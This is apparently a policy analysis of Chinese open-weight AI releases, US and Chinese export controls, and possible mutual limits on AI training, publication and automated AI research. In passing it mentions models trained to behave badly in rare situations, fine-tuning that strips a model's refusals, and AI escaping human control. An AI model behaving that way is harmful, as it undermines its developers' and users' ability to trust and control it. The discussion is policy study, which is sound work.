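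Other cases are less certain. According to Legal 500, BIS says that computing is "for" a Chinese company when a data centre's customer uses it to train models for that company or to supply models to it. The French host would therefore have to be careful if some of its customers were Chinese. If it ran Kimi K3 under a contract with Moonshot, it might have to show that it was not operating the service on Moonshot's behalf. Paying Moonshot a licence fee looks different from giving it computing power, but BIS could interpret the rule more broadly.

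The rule may also change, since BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, but now appears to be claiming wider powers.

As it stands, the rule makes publishing more useful for reaching foreign customers, because serving them from rented chips has become harder. A developer might still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres. This would work better for inference than for training, which requires thousands of chips to work together on one model. The rule therefore restricts training most, and publishing cannot make up for the lost computing power.

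Hosts in some countries will also find it harder to expand. The rule requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whatever models the buyers intend to run. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file reports, so American hosts may run a larger share of China's published models.

Differences among companies modestly support the chip explanation. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, probably including ByteDance and Alibaba. DeepSeek publishes its flagship models, while those two mostly do not. But the larger companies have more ways to make money from a closed model, such as Alibaba's cloud business. Liang also said that DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than they do because it can get "some noncompliant chips", so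 the allocation may be a poor guide to how many chips DeepSeek has.

The February deadline will provide a better test of whether developers publish their weights because they cannot serve everyone. If so, those that served foreign users from rented chips should publish more after the deadline.

### Trust abroad

A foreign user who runs V4-Pro locally or through an American host sends no data to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk lists this kind of reassurance as one of the main benefits of openness and says that Chinese companies gained trust by publishing their weights and model designs.

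The use of Chinese models on American cloud services fits this account, but customers may simply be choosing the models for their price. One could distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether foreign customers use a Chinese model through a local host even when its developer charges less for the same model.

Users in China value the same control. After DeepSeek released R1, many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected its models to their internal systems, and some ran the models on their own premises. Those that did were already in China, so they presumably kept their data in-house for reasons other than concern about sending it there. Some foreign users may share those reasons, and would then want to run an American model themselves too.

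Running a model locally keeps the user's data from the developer, but the user still cannot easily tell from the weights what text the model learned from, or whether its developer trained it to behave badly in rare situations. Users also cannot be sure that new versions will keep coming. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that start-ups and research institutions around the world turned to Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley, and that China's proposed export controls have made them anxious. They could keep using the models they already have, but might not get the next ones.

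Of the six motives, trust gives a developer the strongest reason to release weights in particular. Weights let customers run a model on their own machines and keep their data there, which papers and low prices do not. But Alibaba was willing to give up this advantage for its best model, Qwen4-Max, by withholding the weights, at least for the time being.

### Encouragement from the state

China's government has made open models part of its foreign policy. On 13 September 2026, at a New Delhi summit of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, Xi Jinping said China would lead in creating a BRICS open-source AI community. Members would cooperate on building and using large language models, and China would offer seminars and training courses. He also proposed a shared cloud platform. The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*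 interprets the plan as part of a wider effort to offer an alternative to proprietary systems, which American companies mostly control.

The summit's joint declaration did not mention the plan. It committed members only in general terms to improving access to AI resources while attending to safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) takes the omission as a sign that India, the United Arab Emirates and others have yet to accept China's vision. That may be right, and India is spending public money on its own models. But by ETV Bharat's dates, the members released the declaration on Saturday, the day before Xi's speech, so the omission may mean only that China had not put the plan into the negotiations. China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027 and could raise the plan again.

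Xi also invited BRICS members to join the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China founded in Shanghai this year. According to the Chinese government, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Chinese officials point to DeepSeek and Qwen when they argue for cheaper access to AI in poorer countries, and China's offer of free models is easier to believe because these models already exist.

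None of this shows that companies publish their weights because the government wants them to. DeepSeek had committed to openness by the summer of 2024, before its models had any diplomatic importance. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", though ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, because he was trying to convince them that DeepSeek would be careful with money. ChinaTalk also thinks he is somewhat comfortable being a national champion. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed two months after Xi's speech in New Delhi, so official enthusiasm evidently does not oblige a company to publish its best model.

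It seems more likely that the government found a use for something companies were already doing. Its approval makes publishing weights safer and perhaps earns a company some goodwill. Its disapproval would probably have more effect, because a Chinese company can ignore encouragement much more easily than a prohibition.

### What restraint would cost each motive

The table shows what to expect from a developer with only one of these motives. The last column separates a mutual limit on publishing from a mutual limit on training, because several motives would lead a developer to respond differently to the two.

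| Main motive | Developer reaches the frontier | Developer gains chips | Developer needs revenue | Governments propose a mutual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem | Keeps publishing, at least small models | Little change | Sells large models, gives away small ones | Publishing limit costly, unless it exempts small models; training limit cheap |
| Talent and reputation | Keeps publishing, with more prestige to gain | Little change | Publishes papers but may withhold weights | Publishing limit costly, less so if papers can continue; training limit also costly |
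| Chip shortage | Publishes if it cannot serve all its users | Publishes less | Charges hosts or closes the model | Publishing limit costly while chips are short; training limit cheap |
| Trust abroad | Keeps publishing | Little change | Keeps publishing, but charges large hosts | Publishing limit very costly; training limit cheap |
| Price competition | Closes its best model | Little change | Closes a model that can command a premium | Publishing limit costly for a company that is behind; training limit may help it |
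| State encouragement | Does what Beijing prefers | Little change | Little change unless the state pays | Follows Beijing's decision |

A ban on publishing frontier weights would hurt Chinese developers with almost any of these motives. It would also create a problem for Beijing, which has offered open models to developing countries. Beijing could partly make up for this by giving those countries access to closed models through a shared cloud service like the one Xi proposed, but they would then depend on China much as users of American services depend on the United States.

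A limit on training would preserve most of these benefits. Developers could keep their foreign users, outside hosts and low prices with the models they have already published. If American laboratories stopped training at the same time, those models would also take longer to go out of date.

Reputation is the exception, because researchers win less recognition when a training limit keeps them from attempting more ambitious work. The wish to build AGI is a stronger reason to resist such a limit. Liang told investors that he wants each DeepSeek model to help develop the next one, and that he hopes to cut the gap with the United States to six months and then three. A training limit would block the first aim even if DeepSeek never published another model, and it would also stop closed laboratories from using their models to build better ones. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came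 up in four hours of discussion.

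## How the Chinese government encourages and licenses releases

Xi Jinping set out China's official position on open AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He offered four views on how AI should develop internationally. In Webster's translation, the first was to "persist in openness and common benefit", and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability".

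Webster disagreed with observers who took Xi's praise of open source to mean that China would keep publishing weights whatever the risk. He pointed to Xi's 2014 statement that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". A Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis. Webster thought officials knew that these aims could conflict, insisted on pursuing both, and had not yet decided how to balance them.

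Mandarin generally uses one word for safety and security, so Xi's second view could cover anything from hackers to an AI system that escapes human control. He ended the speech by calling for better measures against "loss of control". Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who notes that "control" here means more than stopping an AI system from going rogue.

Webster also infers that officials did not find the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, since the government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. But officials may not have studied each model closely before its release. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would lead them to restrict releases, because the state already watches online activity closely and developers train the models to observe some political limits. He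 thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so. In the summer, a joint US–UK government analysis still rated the offensive cyber abilities of top Chinese models as significantly behind.

Officials reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting overseas access to their models. Alibaba and Z.ai both published the weights of flagship models in August, so any request for an immediate halt to open releases was unsuccessful. The meetings may have helped officials prepare the export rules that followed in October. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster later wrote that departments had been working on those rules since the first half of the year and had been consulting companies, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

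### The export catalogue and Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry has revised it several times since 2001. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 version, which added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. China had already used the catalogue in the dispute over TikTok in 2020, when it added algorithms to the list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the app unless its owner sold the American business.

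On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among the AI entries.

The announcement also requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, and this duty took effect the same day. The bans and licence requirements remain proposals, and the public could comment on them until 15 November.

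No final text seems to have appeared by early December. On 1 December the law firm Yulchon, in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), still expected the ministries to settle the scope after the comment period. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also described a proposal. Law firms sometimes post articles weeks after writing them, so these dates are only moderate evidence.

### Three tests for a large model

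Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten, on any of several measures, at the time of export.

According to ChinaTalk, the draft counts as core technology a model's weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for improving training or speeding up inference. A company could therefore need a licence to send a foreign partner its training code even if it kept the finished model in China.

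The compute figure matches the one in a 2023 executive order by President Biden and in California's AI safety law, SB 53. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached it by 20 October. Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters for each token, shows how far away the threshold is. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the training text needed to reach it would be:

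10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is almost five times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

The parameter test affects Chinese developers much sooner. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu, all have more than 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk considers total parameters a better guide to the Chinese frontier than training compute, because companies short of chips often choose mixture-of-experts designs, which need little compute for their size. But a company could avoid the licence by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it for longer.

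The ranking test is the vaguest. It relies on mainstream testing organisations in China and abroad and on large industrial platforms, but the draft does not name them. The ranking may be based on measures such as overall performance, specialised abilities, how often people worldwide call the model, safety or training efficiency. A mediocre model could therefore need a licence because it is cheap and popular. Rankings also change, so a model that needed a licence in March might not need one in June if enough competitors had overtaken it.

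DeepSeek and Z.ai had no model above either numerical threshold as of October. Whether they need a licence for their current core technology would therefore depend on which rankings officials accept.

### Banned technologies and sensitive data

The draft would ban some AI exports outright, whatever the size of the model. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm, describes four kinds:

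- AI that writes malicious code, or alters it to evade detection, above set performance levels and with the ability to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.
- High-performance AI agents for use in those same sensitive settings.
- Large models that a company trained on China's "core data" and offers as a service.
- Systems for detecting synthetic media that meet a set accuracy and help manage the risks of sending Chinese network data abroad.

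The draft's cyber rules distinguish between making an attack and finding a vulnerability. AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would need a licence if it met certain benchmarks, but the draft does not ban its export. Defenders use such tools to repair software, though attackers can also use them to break in.

"Important data" is the second most sensitive category in China's data rules, after "core data". A model trained on important data would generally need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this requirement could apply even if the data never left China, because the rule covers what a developer made with the data.

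The draft exempts a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training material and does not substantially improve research ability in the field concerned. The developer must also take security precautions and prevent the model from reproducing the data. If officials measured the share in tokens, a training set the size of V4-Pro's could contain up to 33 billion tokens of important data. A separate exemption covers important data that the public can lawfully obtain. Foreign users could not check whether a model qualified for either exemption, because Chinese developers withhold their training data.

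### What the draft leaves open

The controls would not cover AI technology that is already public, such as the weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which people can already download. The exemption probably applies to each item rather than to the model as a whole, so Moonshot and Alibaba would still need a licence to send those models' unpublished training code abroad.

According to Akin, this exemption covers the banned AI technologies as well as the restricted ones. A rule against exporting something that anyone can download would achieve little. If somebody published a banned tool, other companies could presumably then export it, but whoever published it first might still have broken the law.

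The ministry promises automatic licences for future open releases. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports a spokesperson saying that such exports could proceed once registered. Unlike an exemption, an automatic licence still requires the developer to file, which gives officials notice of the release. Officials have not yet published all the details, so it is unclear how long a filing would take or whether they could refuse one.

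A company that sells API access from China would not need an export licence. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation that export control depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table applies this test to a restricted model, such as a new one with 2.4 trillion parameters.

| How the model reaches foreign users | What leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
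|---|---|---|
| API, app or web service run from China | Answers | No export licence |
| Lightweight version on a phone or computer | A reduced model | No export licence, though the ministry has not fully defined "lightweight" |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Weights, still held by the developer | Automatic licence may apply |
| Published weights | Weights, available to everyone | Automatic licence promised |
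| Weights supplied privately to a foreign customer | Weights, held by that customer | Licence required |

A private sale to one customer would thus face a stricter procedure than a free public release. This suggests that Beijing may want to encourage open source while supervising private transfers. If it only wanted to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, it would be stricter about public releases, because it can investigate one customer but not everyone who downloads a file.

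The ministry's exclusion of APIs applies to models in the restricted category. It does not clearly extend to the banned category, which includes models trained on core data and offered as a service. A company with such a model may therefore not be allowed to sell access to it abroad.

### Registration, and what DeepSeek and MiniMax did

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies. This includes exports that it had begun but not completed by 16 October. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, authorises the use of Chinese technology abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must state the technology's recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. It must also judge for itself whether its technology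 is on the list.

Registration is separate from licensing. Its purpose, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, is to learn about exports and guard against potential risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of the government requiring registration while additions to the catalogue were still in draft, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

The listed cases fit an ordinary contract better than an open release, which has no single recipient and usually no price. But an open licence does authorise people abroad to use the model. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk.

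On 22 October, Yuyuantantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, gave evidence of how this works in practice. The Business Times' headline says DeepSeek and MiniMax won "approval" to deploy models overseas. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports more narrowly, in Chinese, that the companies had completed registration and gone on to open-source technology and authorise its use overseas. That could mean only that they filled in the form and officials raised no objection.

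Neither article names the models or explains why the companies needed to register them. DeepSeek may have concluded that a model below both numerical thresholds met the ranking test, or it may have registered something without being sure the list covered it. Yuyuantantian also had a reason to choose encouraging examples, because it wrote the post to reassure companies that they could operate as usual.

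The registration requirement has not prevented large releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the requirement took effect. But officials were dealing with willing companies during a consultation, so their speed is weak evidence of how they would handle a model that worried them.

### Protecting technology, controlling risk or gaining leverage

The ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Observers have offered three more specific explanations.

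One explanation for the export controls is that Beijing wants to protect intellectual property. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 notes that Chinese solar companies helped create their own competitors by exporting technology and production lines.

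The inclusion of training methods and source code fits this explanation well, because a rival could use them to build its own models. The rule on changes of ownership fits it too. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo the deal. According to ChinaTalk, a similar sale would in future require an export licence, even if the company first moved abroad.

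The promise of automatic licences for open releases need not conflict with protecting intellectual property. A company that publishes weights has chosen to give them away, but it usually keeps its training data and most of its code. The government may accept that choice and still want to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring everything else.

The ministry justifies its controls mainly on security grounds. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use the listed cyber technologies against sensitive systems, and said that controls would help keep AI under human control. These concerns explain the bans on malicious code and on models trained on core data. Two months earlier, Webster had suggested that cyber threats might lead Beijing to tighten its policy.

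Security concerns explain the large-model rule less well. Size and popularity are poor measures of danger, since a small model trained to attack computer networks could do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. The ministry has not announced a safety test that developers must pass to receive an automatic licence. As drafted, the promise of automatic licences even seems to cover open-sourcing restricted tools for finding vulnerabilities. Officials may add conditions in the final rules, but without them the large-model rule would mainly keep the government informed of what companies were publishing.

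The remaining explanation is that Beijing wants something to bargain with. In recent years, China has used the catalogue to list technologies for industries it dominates, such as rare-earth processing and magnet making. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) suggests that regulators are looking for new sources of leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. It describes how China slowed customs clearance of tunnel-boring machines bound for India, apparently because it thought India was using them near the disputed border. HK01 argues that the new controls give China a counterweight to American restrictions on chips.

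China would have much less leverage with AI than with rare earths, because customers can keep using models they have already downloaded and the leading American laboratories have better models. The draft's exemptions also count against this explanation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that solar technology, where China leads the world, gets none of the exemptions or easier licensing that AI and biomedicine get. A government looking mainly for a threat to use in AI negotiations would probably not have promised automatic licences to anyone who publishes.

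Protection of intellectual property explains the large-model rule best, and security explains most of the bans. ChinaTalk points out that Xi connected the two in 2020, when he said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. Leverage over foreign companies is more likely a useful by-product than a goal. Once a licensing system exists, Beijing can make an automatic licence slower or harder to get, which would affect foreign companies that depend on the next Qwen or Kimi model.

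The final rules and the first few refusals should provide better evidence of the government's motives. If officials demanded tests for dangerous abilities, security would look more important. If they treated countries differently for political reasons, the case that they want leverage would be stronger. Refusing to let a foreign buyer acquire unpublished code would be consistent with protecting intellectual property.

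### From an export rule to a limit on development

Even a strict version of these rules would not by itself limit development. A Chinese company could train a model with ten times the threshold compute and sell access to it abroad through an API without an export licence. The draft might slightly encourage companies to keep their best models closed, because selling access requires no application. If closed models brought in more revenue, companies could spend it on larger training runs.

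Other parts of the draft would make it easier for Chinese companies to expand by letting them get automatic licences to build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there, and carry out joint research using foreign resources.

A restraint on development would have to apply before training starts and cover models that a company never meant to release. Officials could estimate the computing needed for a planned run from the number of chips and the time allowed. They could not use a top-ten ranking, because a model cannot be ranked before it is trained. The government would also need clear grounds for refusing permission and inspectors who could detect unreported runs.

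The limit would have to stay in place as technology advanced, because a threshold that rises with the frontier does not stop anyone from advancing it. But the ministry promises to remove technologies from its export list once they are no longer advanced, according to JRJ's full text of the ministry's answers (2026). That is sensible for an export rule, since there is little point in guarding technology that others already have.

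China would probably also need a different legal basis to limit large training runs. Announcement No. 48 relies on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology, which give the ministry authority over trade rather than over research inside China. The October registration duty shows that Beijing can require companies to report on advanced AI from the day it publishes a notice. It could require them to report large training runs in a similar way, and could start from the familiar 10²⁶ FLOP figure. For the restraint to be reciprocal, China would also have to make any limit on those runs depend on what American laboratories did, and nothing in the draft does this.

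## What a mutual limit would have to cover

To restrain AI development together, China and the United States would have to name something that each could limit in its own laboratories, such as training compute or the publication of weights. The claim that open-weight release makes this harder rests on an argument in three steps:

- A mutual limit needs one quantity that both sides can restrict.
- The leading American laboratories keep the frontier behind APIs, while Chinese developers publish models somewhat behind it.
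- Any single limit therefore restricts one country more than the other.

### Unlike forces and unequal numbers

Governments have agreed before to limit unequal forces. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement, which froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 launchers on land and could have up to 950 on submarines, while the United States kept 1,054 on land and could have up to 710 on submarines. American negotiators accepted the lower numbers partly because the freeze did not limit long-range bombers or the number of separately aimed warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both. Launchers were a crude measure of nuclear strength, but each country could count the other's by satellite.

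The unequal numbers soon drew opposition in the United States, and Congress asked that later treaties give both sides equal levels. The next treaty, in 1979, set a ceiling of 2,400 for each. Meanwhile, both countries put more warheads on the launchers they had kept. AI developers under a limit would probably also put their effort into whatever it left out. SALT I also worked because each side was ahead in something. China is ahead in published models, but neither government is likely to treat this as equal to the American advantage in compute.

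Negotiators could use more than one measure. China's draft export rules, for example, apply to a model that meets any one of three tests, based on compute, parameters or ranking. That works well enough for deciding which companies must apply for a licence, but for a mutual limit the two governments would still have to agree what number of parameters is equivalent to a given amount of compute.

The contrast between closed American models and open Chinese ones is also less sharp than the argument suggests. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, and Alibaba has done the same since November. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120B. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that it was trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek's R1. A limit on either open or closed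 models would therefore restrict some companies in both countries. But the contrast does hold at the frontier, because none of the leading American laboratories publishes the weights of its best model.

Whether a limit restricts the two countries unequally depends on which limit they choose and how high they set it.

### Four models under four limits

Four imaginary models make the differences easier to see:

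- A closed American model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The figure is an assumption, because the leading laboratories do not disclose their training compute.
- An open-weight Chinese model with 2.4 trillion parameters that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the largest Chinese models released by October.
- An open-weight Chinese model with one trillion parameters that took about 10²⁵ FLOP and ranks in the global top ten.
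- A modified version of that top-ten model. A company in a third country has fine-tuned it to program better and to stop refusing requests.

| Limit | Closed American model | Open 2.4-trillion model | Open top-ten model | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed, with fivefold room | Allowed, with tenfold room | Allowed |
| No model above a set level of dangerous ability | Probably reaches the level first | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | May exceed the level even if the original does not |
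| No publication of weights near the frontier | Unaffected | Forbidden | Forbidden | Maker already has the weights |
| 90-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | Must wait | Must wait, and so must publication | Must wait, and so must publication | Rule would have to cover users as well as developers |

### A cap on training compute

Draft treaties have included compute caps for some years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

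With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the American laboratory could train its next model with at most a fifth of the compute it used for the last one. The Chinese developer at 2 × 10²⁵ could still grow fivefold. The time before it reached the cap depends on how fast its training runs grow:

years of room = log(10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10²⁵) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

China would reach the cap in one year if its training runs grow fivefold each year, in about 18 months if they triple each year, and in about two years and four months if they double. Chip shortages make slower growth more likely, particularly now that the United States restricts the renting of chips abroad. With American chip controls in place, China would therefore give up less by accepting the cap, because it would be promising not to do something it could not yet do.

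The unequal treatment would end once the Chinese developer reached the cap. Both countries would then be training at the same scale, so the United States would have lost its advantage. Washington might object to that more than to the year of inequality before it.

The effect on each developer depends heavily on the level of the cap. A cap at 5 × 10²⁶ would let the American laboratory repeat its largest run and let the Chinese developer scale up 25-fold, which would take two years at fivefold annual growth. A cap at 2 × 10²⁵ would immediately stop both from growing, but the American laboratory would also have to cut its training runs to a twenty-fifth of their size. These calculations are the same whether or not the models are open.

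Scher and colleagues would set the cap much lower. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The largest Chinese runs are about 20 times the proposed limit, and the imaginary American model is 500 times the limit. Both countries would have to stop training at this scale immediately, possibly for decades. A council led by the two countries would govern the agreement and bring in others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will does not exist.

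Their overview of the agreement does not distinguish between open and closed models, since the cap applies to training, but the agreement would affect them differently. Nobody could keep more than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so secret training on that scale would be impractical. Running a published model would be easy by comparison. The 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and the top-ten model would take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The chips' owner could run it, or the modified version, without an inspector present.

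Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control its use as well as further training. Controlling use would be much harder if the model had been published, because nobody would know where all the copies were. A cap on training therefore works best if it comes before anyone publishes a model that is dangerous to run.

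A cap on training compute would have to specify whether a modified model's total includes the original training. Suppose the maker of the modified version fine-tuned it on a billion tokens and the model uses 32 billion parameters for each one. By the usual rule, this took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fifty-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. If a cap counts only new training, a developer can start from published weights, add almost the full permitted amount, and publish the result for someone else to do the same. If it counts everything since the first training run, then under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP even an hour of fine-tuning the top-ten model would be illegal, as would much ordinary business use. The same question applies to closed models, but only their owners could build on them to get around a cap that counts only new training.

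Capped developers would also keep learning to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer held to 10²⁶ FLOP could match today's 5 × 10²⁶ model in about 18 months. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years to hold ability constant, which is close to the level at which monitoring begins. This is why the draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms. Papers about training methods may matter more here than published weights, because every capped developer could use the methods.

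### A capability threshold

The two governments could instead forbid models that can do particular dangerous things, such as guide someone through making a biological weapon. Compute is only a rough guide to such abilities, whereas testing can detect them directly. The same limit would apply to both countries, and the United States would probably reach it first. If Chinese models stay less than a year behind, China would reach it soon afterwards.

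A ranking could not serve as the line, because ten models would always be in the top ten, even if every laboratory stopped work.

Tests of ability have their own drawback because they come after training. Scher and colleagues prefer a cautious compute cap because researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A threshold that is easy to state can also be hard to apply. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Laboratories could not obey such a law until someone specified how to recognise AI that powerful.

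In a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass the same tests before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend). Amodei thought the tests would have to be worldwide to be effective, and that China might agree because it also had an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would lose little from a rule that made open release harder. But Amodei also called harmless open-weight models a public good and opposed banning open-weight models as a category.

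Giving every model the same test is hard. Testers can judge a closed model with its safeguards in place, as long as the developer keeps them there, but they have to judge an open-weight model by what it could do once someone had removed its refusals. The top-ten model might pass with its refusals intact and fail once modified. Testing every modified version would be impractical, since Qwen models alone have more than 300,000 derivatives. The testers would have to modify the original themselves, as a determined misuser would, and judge the result.

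An open model might then fail where an equally capable closed model passed. Chinese developers could reasonably complain that this burdened them more than their American rivals. But the stricter treatment would follow from a real difference in how much control developers keep over their models, and it would apply equally to an American company that published its weights.

Exempting open models would not solve the problem either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argues in *AI #179 Part 2*, when discussing an American bill called the FRONTIER Act, that no law can both guarantee that anyone may post any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. The same would be true of a treaty. If Beijing secured an exemption, a developer whose model failed the tests could get round them by publishing it openly.

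### A limit on publishing weights

A ban on publishing frontier weights would burden China rather than the United States, the reverse of a compute cap, because only the two Chinese developers would have to change what they do. The ban would come too late to affect the modified version, because its maker already has the weights.

In July, reports emerged that American officials were considering a unilateral ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights. Amodei responded that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to cause harm are not usually legitimate American businesses.

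He was more worried that an authoritarian government might build models stronger than America's and use them for war or repression. The most dangerous model, he wrote, might be one that a country trained in secret and shared only with its army and security services. A ban on publication would not prevent that and, if anything, would make it normal to keep strong models secret.

The two governments would also have to say which models were close enough to the frontier to count. They might find a delay easier to agree on than a ban. If open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months, delaying each release by six months would put them roughly ten months behind. Researchers and poorer countries would still get the weights eventually, but Chinese developers would lose some of the commercial benefit of releasing them. Alibaba and Moonshot published the weights of this year's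 flagships within two weeks of starting to sell access, presumably because a model attracts most interest when it is new.

### A limit on AI-driven research

The newest proposals concern recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build the next generation of models. If this greatly sped up progress, neither a compute cap nor a rule about releases would directly control the speed of progress.

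Employees of the leading laboratories raised the problem in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. Willison counts 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that capabilities might accelerate faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. They described each company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces most of the letter.

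This statement requests the means to set a limit but does not propose one. It specifies no quantity and does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) found their wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures from rival companies, but it also left "pacing" undefined. In November, Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that still no one knew what pacing meant or how to do it. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take it to mean somehow slowing progress towards fully automated AI research. They recommend preparing now, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved smaller than the signatories feared.

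In September, Amodei (2026) made the idea more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three parts: evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested international talks could consider a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

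By the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, under American law rather than a treaty, before a powerful new model could help develop a more advanced one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait applies to new models that advance the frontier and exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

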